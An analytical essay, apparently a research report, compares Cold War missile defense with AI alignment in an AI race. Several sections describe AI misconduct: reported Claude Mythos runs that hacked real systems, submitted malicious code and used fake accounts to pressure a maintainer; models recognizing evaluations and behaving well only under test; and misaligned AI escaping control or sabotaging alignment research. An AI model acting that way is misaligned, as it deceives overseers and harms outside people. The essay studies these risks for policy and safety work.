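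The firms earn more if both keep pace with safety research than if both race, as long as the yearly risk from racing is above (1 − g)k. Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and k is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If g is 0.5 and k is 4 percent, the threshold is 2 percent a year.

An alignment breakthrough could change either side of this comparison. If it cut the yearly risk of racing from 3 percent to 1 percent, the firms would earn more by racing. If it instead raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, the threshold would fall to 1 percent. With the risk still at 3 percent, the case for pacing would then be stronger, because firms that move at the speed of safety research give up less when that research is faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress generally favors pacing, although even safety research close to full speed does not rule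 out a race.

Fudenberg and Koh's result qualifies xarkn's claim. A discovery that makes today's frontier AI less dangerous encourages a race, but one that lastingly speeds up safety research encourages restraint. They studied profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Fearon's objection

In all of these models, the winner gets a prize, and in several it gets almost everything. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the prize is so large. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a state with superintelligence would remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation unless it could disarm its rival with a first strike or build a nearly perfect defense. He thinks neither is likely.

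A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts would have to work together in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 percent. Fearon adds that the attacker could not estimate its odds reliably. The defender could also add decoys and choose its moves at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict random moves without the necessary information.

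Fearon thinks defense is even harder. An enemy could add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably, and tracking them all would soon become computationally impossible. Fearon also suggests that a desperate nuclear power might attack without missiles by smuggling small bombs into its opponent's cities and hiding them there, much as smugglers bring large volumes of drugs into well-guarded countries.

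Fearon uses North Korea as an example of how a secure deterrent can protect a weak state. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Similarly, enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

If Fearon is right, the second step of the argument for a race is much weaker. Suppose the gain from sole control in the worked game is 5 instead of 25, and the rival's loss is also 5. A state then expects to gain from racing alone only if p is above 0.95. At p = 0.9 it expects to lose 5.5, so the breakthrough that started a race in the original game no longer starts one. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a similar conclusion by the analyst Coates, who thinks technical conditions make it unlikely that sole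 possession of powerful AI would give a decisive advantage.

The objection also applies to *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, because they want to test the case for racing on its own terms. Without that assumption, a state has less reason to race and its rivals have less reason to attack.

### Replies to Fearon

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may act on their fears. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

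Fearon accepts part of this. He thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan a first strike because the odds had improved, but considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more serious risk. He also concedes that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces, and that states might then restore them through a costly and dangerous arms race. Much of the case for arms-race instability is therefore unrefuted, since McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond to an American shield this way.

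Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's doubts about reasoning from something as hard to conceive of as superintelligence. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a strange possibility must be an unlikely one, but it does not address Fearon's more specific point that an attacker would have to trust thousands of untested steps.

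Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been out of reach more because of cost than because of physics. Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could let the leading AI state develop and build military hardware at a tenth of the cost. That state could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A head of state might find such a strike easier to consider.

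Pimpale's numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it must stop costs $1 million. The defense wins once the interceptor costs only $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The predicted tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The side firing the missiles could still add decoys, which cost much less than missiles. Pimpale also does not discuss smuggled bombs or explain how an attacker could test such an operation before staking its cities on it.

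The argument about how states would behave before the weapons exist is stronger. Pimpale expects that if major powers came to believe AI might undermine their deterrents, they would build more weapons, give leaders less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning of attack. They would also have reason to target a rival's AI and chip industries. A state that was behind would have to act early, because the leading state's AI might soon be too capable to contain. Governments would face this pressure while the evidence about an alignment method was still poor.

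Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents, which is the danger that alignment is meant to remove. Threatening to destroy a country's cities may deter its government, but there is no reason to expect it to deter an AI that has escaped that government's control. With the smaller prize of 5, a rival that faces another state's attempt expects to lose 43 at p = 0.6 and 14.5 at p = 0.9. Most of that loss comes from the risk of an escape, so an alignment breakthrough would make the rival much safer. This would keep the peace only if both governments accepted Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence and believed that the method worked.

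## Imperfect shields and partial confidence in alignment

Even a missile shield that is nearly useless against a full attack can tempt its owner to strike first, because a first strike leaves fewer warheads for it to stop. An alignment method that works only some of the time might tempt a state in a similar way, although its failures would probably follow a different pattern than a shield's.

### A shield that works only after a first strike

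Suppose the enemy has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike would leave it with 200. The shield has 200 interceptors, and each has a 90 percent chance of destroying the warhead it attacks. The shield therefore stops about 180 warheads in an attack of 200 or more.

| | Warheads that reach the owner if the enemy strikes first | Warheads that reach the owner if the owner strikes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
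| No shield | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Shield | 820 | 20 | 41 |

The ratio matters to a leader who thinks war may be coming. If harm were proportional to the number of warheads, the leader would expect less harm from striking first than from waiting whenever the chance of an enemy attack was above 1 divided by the ratio. That threshold is 20 percent without the shield and 2.4 percent with it.

In reality the first hundred warheads would do most of the damage. If 100 are enough to destroy the owner's society, then 200 are as bad as 1,000, and without a shield the owner gains nothing by striking first. With the shield, the 20 warheads that get through might destroy a fifth of the country, so striking first looks better than waiting if the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. On either measure, the shield lowers the chance of enemy attack at which striking first looks better than waiting.

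The example assumes that the enemy fires all 200 of its surviving warheads. In a ragged retaliation, damaged command posts might launch only 100. The shield could then send two interceptors at each one. If the interceptors fail independently, each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting past both, so on average one gets through.

The enemy can respond before any war by adding warheads, which may cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. But if a first strike always destroys 80 percent of the enemy's force, it needs 1,900 warheads, 900 more than it has, to get 200 past the shield. It could get the same result by hiding its existing 1,000 warheads well enough that 380 survive instead of 200.

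Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, applied this reasoning to the small American shield in Alaska and California. They agreed with its critics that Russia or China could overwhelm it with warheads and decoys, but argued that such a shield would still be valuable "as an adjunct to a U.S. first-strike capability," because a devastated enemy would have few warheads or decoys left. In their computer model, a surprise American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, missile submarine and long-range land-based missile.

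Lieber and Press warned that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that their result did not make such an attack likely. Their figures predate most of China's buildup.

Leaders may not reason this way. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, found that the motives analysts suggest for a first strike mostly involve desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. This makes precise thresholds like 2.4 percent hard to believe. But a fatalistic leader, who has stopped comparing war with peace, is also the one most likely to care whether they strike first or second.

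### RAND's calculus of first-strike stability

In the 1980s, a RAND Corporation team led by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, tried to measure that difference. Kent explains the method in a memoir RAND published in 2008. He objected that deterrence theorists compared the consequences of starting a nuclear war with those of peace. In a crisis, a leader might instead compare striking first with waiting and perhaps absorbing the enemy's first strike.

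Kent defined a state's cost in a nuclear war as D + 0.3(1 − E), where D is the share of its own society that the war destroys and E is the share of the enemy's. The second term reflects an assumption that leaders also want to damage the enemy, but care less about that than about protecting themselves. If the war destroys 70 percent of each society, the cost to each side is 0.70 + 0.09, or 0.79. For each side, the team divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplied the two ratios to get an index. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal.

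In the example above, assume that each state can destroy the other whoever strikes first, except where the shield prevents it. Without the shield, every cost is 1 and so is the index. With it, the owner's cost is 0.2 if it strikes first and 1 if it strikes second. The enemy's cost is 1 if it strikes first and 1.24 if it strikes second, because by waiting it loses most of its ability to hurt the owner. The index falls to about 0.16. Most of the fall comes from the owner's incentive to strike first, but the unshielded enemy now has one too.

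In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting, given the offensive forces of the time, and found no undue instability. They also found that merely cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

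Kent and Thaler (1990) then added missile defenses to the analysis in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They concluded that a nationwide defense built by either superpower to compete with the other's missiles would generally erode stability. A low level of defense might be harmless, because it could stop an accidental launch, an unauthorized one or an attack by a third country without threatening the other superpower's ability to retaliate. But the first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to go beyond that level.

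Kent's memoir calls the dangerous range a "sinkhole." With the forces of about 1989, it lay where the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet shield 2,000 to 5,000. At those levels, each side could greatly limit the damage to itself by striking first. When Kent showed this map to a senior official of the missile defense program, the official pointed close to the middle of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be."

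Equal shields would not have solved the problem, as one of Kent's illustrations shows. In it, each shield can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads, 5,000 of which can destroy missile silos. The United States has 2,000 warheads in silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea.

- If the Soviet Union strikes first with its 5,000 silo-destroying warheads, 1,200 get through and eliminate 1,200 American warheads. The United States fires its remaining 3,800, and the Soviet shield stops them all.
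- If the United States strikes first, the Soviet shield stops all 1,500 of the American warheads that could destroy silos. The Soviet Union fires back with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through.

The Soviet Union could thus survive a missile war, but only by starting it. Kent called this "conditional survival." The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, warned in 1985 that both sides could end up in this position at once if each had enough defense to save either most of its land-based missiles or most of its cities, but not both. The agency agreed with RAND about where the danger lay, but judged the net effect of missile defenses on crisis stability too complex to settle in its study.

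Two superpowers might still have built strong shields without passing through the sinkhole. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, set two main conditions for this. The shields had to be hard to attack, and both sides had to protect their offensive missiles as weapons for destroying silos improved. Kent's memoir adds that the United States would have had to build its shield at nearly twice the Soviet rate, because Soviet missiles were better at destroying silos.

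The index does not count how a strong shield can tempt its owner to start a war. McNamara's figures showed that such a shield greatly reduces the losses its owner would suffer in a war it started. Yet the index rates the situation as fairly stable when one side has a very strong shield and the other has none, because neither side then gains much by going first instead of second.

### A flawed alignment method with less to control

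A state could make a flawed alignment method more likely to work by limiting the AI it is used on. The state could run fewer copies of its AI, confine them to narrow tasks such as chip design, or build a weaker system. If the method had a 60 percent chance of controlling an unrestricted superintelligence, it might have a 90 percent chance of controlling a restricted one.

In the previous section's worked game, racing alone was worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.8. Restrictions that raise confidence above that level may still not justify an attempt, because they also make the AI less valuable. At 90 percent confidence and a loss of 100 from failure, the restricted AI must be worth more than 11.1, which is about 44 percent of the unrestricted AI's value of 25. A first strike involves a different trade-off, since it uses up warheads but can leave the attacker stronger than its enemy.

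Unlike a first strike, the restrictions would also make a rival safer. The rival would worry that the state could quietly lift them once it felt confident or fell behind.

Sabotage is a closer parallel to the first strike. Racing could leave a state with too little confidence in its AI's alignment to proceed, so it might first disable its rival's AI project and then continue its own slowly. An alignment method too unreliable for a race could then be good enough for a state with no competitor, much as a leaky missile shield can be good enough after a counterforce strike. The rival would have reason to fear both the method and the attack. The plan would fail if the sabotage gained too little time or provoked serious retaliation.

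Partial confidence in alignment is dangerous somewhat like partial shields are, since the rival in the worked game was worst off when the other state was barely confident enough to try. But near-perfect alignment on both sides, unlike near-perfect shields, would still leave the two states competing over whose AI is stronger.

### Failures that come one by one or all at once

A missile shield can stop some warheads and miss others, but a flaw in one copy of an AI model is likely to be in all of them, because the copies share the same weights. The table compares a shield that has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of 200 warheads with an alignment method that has a 90 percent chance of working on a model with 200 copies. The comparison assumes that interceptors fail independently and that copies fail together.

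| | Shield against 200 warheads | Alignment method for 200 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 20 | 20 |
| Usual result | About 12 to 28 failures | No failures |
| Chance of 100 or more failures | Practically zero | 10 percent |

A 90 percent effective shield reduces the damage from an attack to about a tenth, while 90 percent confidence in an alignment method leaves a one-in-ten chance of the whole disaster. With 200 warheads in one case and 200 AI systems in the other, a country that could survive 20 warheads but not 100 can count on surviving the attack, yet it has a 10 percent chance of facing 200 flawed systems. A government that compared only the averages would miss this difference, because the average is 20 in both cases.

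A cautious state should therefore find the alignment method less tempting than the shield, but a careless state might find it more tempting, because nine times out of ten the state would see no failures.

Running fewer copies can reduce the opportunities for harm, but not the chance that the model has the flaw. Suppose each flawed copy has a 1 percent chance of escaping, independently of the others. If the model is flawed, the chance of at least one escape is 87 percent with 200 copies and 18 percent with 20. Given the 10 percent chance of a flaw, the overall risks are 8.7 and 1.8 percent. Running fewer copies would help less if the copies cooperated, or if a capable system waited for an opportunity that was almost sure to succeed.

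Shared flaws are not worse in every respect. If the flaws were independent, there would almost always be about 20 unsafe copies among the 200, and one escape might be enough for a catastrophe. But the other 180 could help monitor them. If the copies shared a flaw, a developer that used them to monitor each other would have no sound copy to rely on.

Missile shields can suffer shared failures too. An unexpected decoy might fool the sensors that guide every interceptor, or a software error might disable the whole system. In that case, the 20 warheads in the first example could become 200. The difference is one of degree, but a large one, because interceptors are separate machines while copies of a model are identical.

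### Layered safeguards

Supporters of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative argued that several imperfect layers could together make a good shield. If each of three layers stopped 80 percent of the warheads that reached it, only 0.8 percent would get past all three. This calculation holds if the layers fail independently.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by a researcher at the company, proposes a similar approach to alignment. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay concerns early artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The process would work as follows:

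1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using existing methods.
2. They audit it in several different ways, for instance by studying its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behavior.
3. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again.
4. Once the model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. New warning signs send them back to the third step.

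The researcher doubts that a thorough understanding of how to prevent misalignment will arrive in time, but argues that catching it may be much easier. No single test will be reliable enough, on this view, but about half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in an early AGI. To evade them all, a model would have to hide its intentions from examiners who could read its written reasoning and inspect and alter its internal states, and it would have to tell real opportunities for harm from artificial tests.

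The main objection is that the layers may fail together. Suppose each of six tests catches 70 percent of dangerously misaligned models. If the tests are independent, about 1 such model in 1,400 gets past all six. But if 1 in 10 recognizes the tests and behaves well during them, at least 1 in 10 gets past. Adding more behavioral tests would not lower that figure. Leading models can now often detect when developers are testing them, so the difficulty of recognizing tests is a weaker obstacle to deception than the essay assumed.

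Tests that examine a model's internal workings could still catch a misaligned model that behaves well under observation, so the variety of tests matters more than their number. The essay also recommends having researchers build a misaligned model that can get past every safeguard. If they succeed, the safeguards need work. Failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, since the researchers can try only a few of the ways a model could be misaligned.

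Repeated testing creates another problem, which the essay calls selection pressure. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may end up with a misaligned model that is good at passing the tests. The table assumes that the tests together catch 99 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that each training run is a fresh attempt.

| Chance that a training run produces a misaligned model | Average number of runs until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
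|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 50 | 50 percent |

The same tests justify great confidence if alignment is fairly easy and almost none if it is very hard. Developers can improve their chances by finding and fixing the real cause of each failure, but they can worsen them if their corrections teach the model to hide the problem. The researcher thinks excellent versions of all the proposed safeguards might survive thousands of rounds, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three of them.

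Layered safeguards also resemble the missile shield that can stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. According to the Anthropic essay, the approach will probably start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning, because they might find ways around the safeguards that no human tester would think of. In most race models, those systems are the prize. The hope is that less capable AI could help researchers learn to align them. But if the AI systems doing this research shared an undetected flaw, they could sabotage the work.

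The plan depends on developers having enough time to investigate warning signs and retrain. According to the essay, investigating more risks, and in more depth, is prudent when other developers are not already taking much greater risks. In a race, a developer would therefore have reason to examine fewer warnings.

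## Whether a shield or an alignment method can be known to work

Even a patient developer might not be able to tell whether an alignment method works, and the builders of missile defenses had the same difficulty. Whether a defense works is a separate question from whether its owner has good reason to trust it and whether a rival can tell. A defense might work although its owner has no good reason to trust it, and a government might trust one that will fail. A rival, who sees less than the owner, could overestimate or underestimate the defense.

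### Software that nobody could rehearse

The best-known argument that nobody could ever trust a nationwide shield came from one of the Strategic Defense Initiative's own advisers. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why he had resigned that June from the program's panel on computing. David Parnas had spent more than 20 years on software research, including work on programs for military aircraft, and had no general objection to weapons projects. His subject was the battle-management software, which would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets within minutes. He reasoned as follows:

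1. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in the strain, so engineers can learn a lot from a few tests. Software has no such regularity. One altered input can send a program down a different path, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all.
2. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and fixing what goes wrong. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.
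3. Nobody could do this with battle-management software. The enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack and destroy some of the satellites and computers on which the program relied. The war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix a mistake.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence," that the project had succeeded. The software might still have worked in an attack, but no president could have known that beforehand.

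He also considered whether mathematicians could prove the software correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. Length is now much less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Writing the specification is still an obstacle. Nobody in 1985 could specify what Soviet decoys would look like, and nobody today can specify in code what it means for an AI to pursue what its controllers intend.

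### The panel's reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, reported in December 1985 that engineers could build the software with technology available within several years (*Summer Study 1985*, 1985). But the panel accepted much of the case against the software. It thought software was running into firm limits of complexity and reliability, and called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defense.

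The panel proposed changing the shield's design to suit the software. Earlier plans had relied on tight coordination among all the weapons and sensors. The panel preferred a looser arrangement, in which testers could try out small parts and infer how the whole system would perform.

That inference is sound only if the parts fail for separate reasons. If one group of weapons stops 70 percent of its targets in a trial, 100 such groups should do about as well, unless the Soviet Union has a decoy that fools all of them. Loose coordination removes coordination errors, but it does not help testers discover what an enemy has hidden.

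The panel also had a more modest aim than Reagan, who had hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." It did not expect early versions of the shield to be nearly perfect. They would be useful mainly for making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. The United States would not have to trust the shield for that, as long as Soviet planners could not rule out that it worked. But the same uncertainty would also have given the Soviets a reason to build more missiles.

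The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) came closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically when first used in a war.

### The record of American interceptors

The system that now defends the American mainland is much smaller than anything Reagan's planners had in mind. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Testers can fire one interceptor at one target, and they hit the target in 12 of 21 tests from 1999 through 2023.

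If the odds were the same in each test, 12 hits in 21 tests would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about one in three to three in four. If the military fires four interceptors at each warhead and they fail independently, a warhead has a 20 percent chance of getting through at the low end of that range and a 0.4 percent chance at the high end. A president could not tell from this record which figure was closer.

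The tests were also easier than a war would be, because crews generally knew roughly when a target would appear and where it would come from. But engineers have improved the interceptors since the early failures. The record justifies some confidence that they could stop a few simple missiles, but none that they could stop hundreds of warheads with good decoys. Fearon similarly objected that no attacker could rehearse a disarming first strike.

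### Cheap trials

Developers can test an AI model far more often than a missile program can test a shield. To be 95 percent sure that something fails less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. No missile program could afford even 300 trials, but an AI developer can run millions and have other AI systems read the results.

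Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of the search. In several security tests, the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

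Developers can also release a model gradually, watch how it behaves and withdraw it if something goes wrong. So today's AI models get the long period of use and correction that Parnas thought battle-management software would never have. If alignment failures were like ordinary software errors, this would be a strong reason to expect developers could learn to trust their methods.

### Tests that a model recognizes

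Unlike an interceptor, an AI model can behave differently because it is in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

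A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to tell the two apart by examining the model's internal states during its own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of the audit records, signs that the model thought it was in a test were connected to a concrete choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the model's awareness.

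A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

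Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behavior as evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, since otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result.

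Newer Claude models did better, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The results are evidence that alignment methods are improving if the cause was training, but only that the models have become better at spotting tests if it was awareness.

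The difference could decide whether a state races. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its new AI is dangerously misaligned. If the AI passes tests that catch 95 percent of misaligned systems and never reject a sound one, that chance falls to about 3 percent. But if half of all misaligned systems would recognize the tests and behave well during them, and the tests catch 95 percent of the rest, passing lowers the chance only to about 26 percent. With the payoffs of the earlier race game, a government that ignored this possibility would expect to gain about 21 by racing alone, when it should expect to lose about 7.

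### A low rating and its caveats

Anthropic's assessments are the most detailed public example of a developer judging whether it can trust its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues roughly that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It also argues that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, given the company's experience with earlier models, its training process and its tests, and that monitoring would probably stop most of the harm from narrower problems.

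Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating but acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

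The risk report also lists ways the judgment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly, or notice tests more often, than the company believes. Their abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as developers build larger models.

Much of the argument for a low rating relies on experience with earlier models, which is a good guide if AI behavior changes smoothly as capability grows. A sudden change would undermine the whole method, because a long record of safe models may then reveal little about the first one capable of escaping. Parnas made the same distinction between bridges and software.

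### The first trial that counts

An AI that could seize control of its surroundings would have a reason to wait for a real chance, and developers cannot easily stage one. A sufficiently capable system might recognize a fake opportunity, and the tests are supposed to prevent a real one, so the first realistic trial would be deployment.

| | SDI shield | AI models in use today | First AI able to escape control |
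|---|---|---|---|
| Trials under real conditions | None before a war | Constant | None before it has a chance to escape |
| Time to correct a failure | Minutes | Days to months | Possibly none |
| Can the system recognize a test? | No | Often | Probably |

The first AI able to escape control is therefore more like Reagan's shield than like the models people use now. The comparison is weaker if AI improves in small steps, because an early escape attempt might be clumsy enough for developers to stop it and learn from it. The 2026 incidents were failures of this kind, whereas nobody could have arranged a small nuclear war to find the faults in a shield.

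Missile defense was easier to test than alignment in one respect. When a warhead got past an interceptor, testers knew the interceptor had failed, whereas a misaligned model that behaves well in a test looks the same as an aligned one. Testers of a missile shield might never see the conditions of a real attack, but they could trust the results they did see.

### What a rival can see

Satellites could photograph radars and interceptor launchers, and each side knew roughly how many the other had. Counting them did not reveal how well they worked, and it did not always reveal their purpose, as the American misreading of the Tallinn air defenses showed. But the analysts who argued about Tallinn were looking at physical installations that took years to build.

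An alignment method might be a change in training data or a new way of reading a model's internal states, so it would need no new buildings. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even progress in AI capabilities is hard to follow from outside. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had used much less computing infrastructure than American companies, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

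MAIM depends on each state noticing when a rival gets too close to superintelligence, and Arnold describes two ways this could go wrong. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing, conclude that China was about to pull ahead, and sabotage it needlessly. Or Washington might miss a new model design and respond too late. Arnold adds that work spread over many laboratories would stretch intelligence agencies, and that the spying needed to watch a rival could also be used to steal its methods.

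Alignment is even harder to observe. DeepSeek's advance became obvious once people could use the model and see how well it performed. An alignment advance would show up mainly as an absence of bad behavior, but a misaligned model can also behave well when it recognizes that it is being tested.

Even decent intelligence would produce many false alarms about an event as rare as an alignment breakthrough. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 2 percent chance that China has made one this year. Suppose also that American agencies would detect a real breakthrough 70 percent of the time and would report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. If they report a breakthrough, the chance that it is real is only one in eight.

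AI rivals can test some of each other's models, whereas Soviet engineers never got to fire a test warhead at an American interceptor. Many Chinese models are free to download, so American researchers can test them, and Chinese researchers can test any American model they can access. But this works only for released models, and a state would probably keep its most important ones private. Inspectors could examine those too, although any inspection agreement would expose secrets that a government would hesitate to share.

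Public statements are poor evidence of AI progress. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what advanced AI will do in order to attract investment, and that the US government has little influence over those claims. Arnold expects governments to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. A foreign intelligence agency would have to account for both exaggeration and understatement.

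A statement meant to reassure the public could also alarm a rival. When a company announces that its models are safe, customers take this to mean they can use them, but a foreign government might take it to mean the company no longer has a reason to slow down.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before very advanced AI is more dangerous than its arrival. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because each side would have a clearer idea of where the other stood. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also give developers less time to test alignment methods.

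### Which mistake is likelier

In the history of missile defense, the more common error was for a rival to overestimate a shield. McNamara's planners prepared for far more interceptors than the Soviet Union was building, because underestimating a shield seemed more dangerous than overestimating it. People were often more skeptical of their own country's shield. McNamara doubted that a heavy American shield would be worth building, and Parnas and the Office of Technology Assessment publicly doubted SDI while it was still a research program.

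With alignment, the likelier mistake is probably that the owner trusts a method that doesn't work. A misaligned model can pass its tests, and developers who have spent years on a method will want to believe the results. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, which is evidence that a developer can resist this. But the most worrying failures are those that nobody notices, and Anthropic raised the rating after failures that people happened to notice.

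A rival is more likely to miss a real alignment breakthrough than to imagine one. It would still have plenty of false alarms, but most would be about chips, data centers and capabilities. These alarms could be dangerous because leaders act on what they believe, but Mueller notes that leaders tend to avoid war when they know the risks are large. A mistaken fear of falling behind would therefore more often lead to a faster race than to an attack.

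Cold War missile planners overestimated shields because they planned for the worst case, which was always that the enemy's shield worked. Worst-case planning gives less guidance about alignment methods, because the worst case depends on what a government fears. A government that fears domination would assume that its rival's method works, while one that fears an escaped AI would assume that it does not. Either might favor sabotage without any evidence about the method.

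This judgment about which error is more likely is based on a few years of evidence from systems much weaker than superintelligence. It could change if a government announced an alignment breakthrough as publicly as Reagan announced his shield, because its rivals could then overestimate that specific breakthrough.

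## The Nitze criteria applied to claims about alignment

Governments probably won't have proof that an alignment method works, so they would need a standard for deciding when the evidence is good enough to act on. The Reagan administration faced a similar problem with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and adopted a standard known as the Nitze criteria.

### Where the criteria came from

Paul Nitze advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control. He presented the standard in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The main subject of the speech, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was a long-term plan in which the superpowers would make deep cuts in offensive nuclear weapons, rely increasingly on non-nuclear defenses, and perhaps eventually eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. Nitze said that the United States would deploy new defenses only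 if they met three conditions:

1. They worked.
2. They could survive an attack on the defenses themselves.
3. They were cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense cost less than the added offense needed to defeat it.

Nitze's cost condition required that expanding the defense be so cheap that "the other side has no incentive to add additional offensive capability" (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *A Curious Criterion*).

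On 30 May 1985 Reagan issued NSDD 172, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a directive on how officials should describe the program. He named only two conditions, writing that defenses would be desirable "only if they are survivable and cost-effective at the margin." Each condition answered a common fear about SDI. Critics said a shield would harm crisis stability, and Reagan agreed that an enemy might be tempted to strike first at one that was easy to destroy. Critics also expected a Soviet buildup, and Reagan answered that new missiles would be a poor investment if the United States could offset them for less. He called this "much more than an economic argument."

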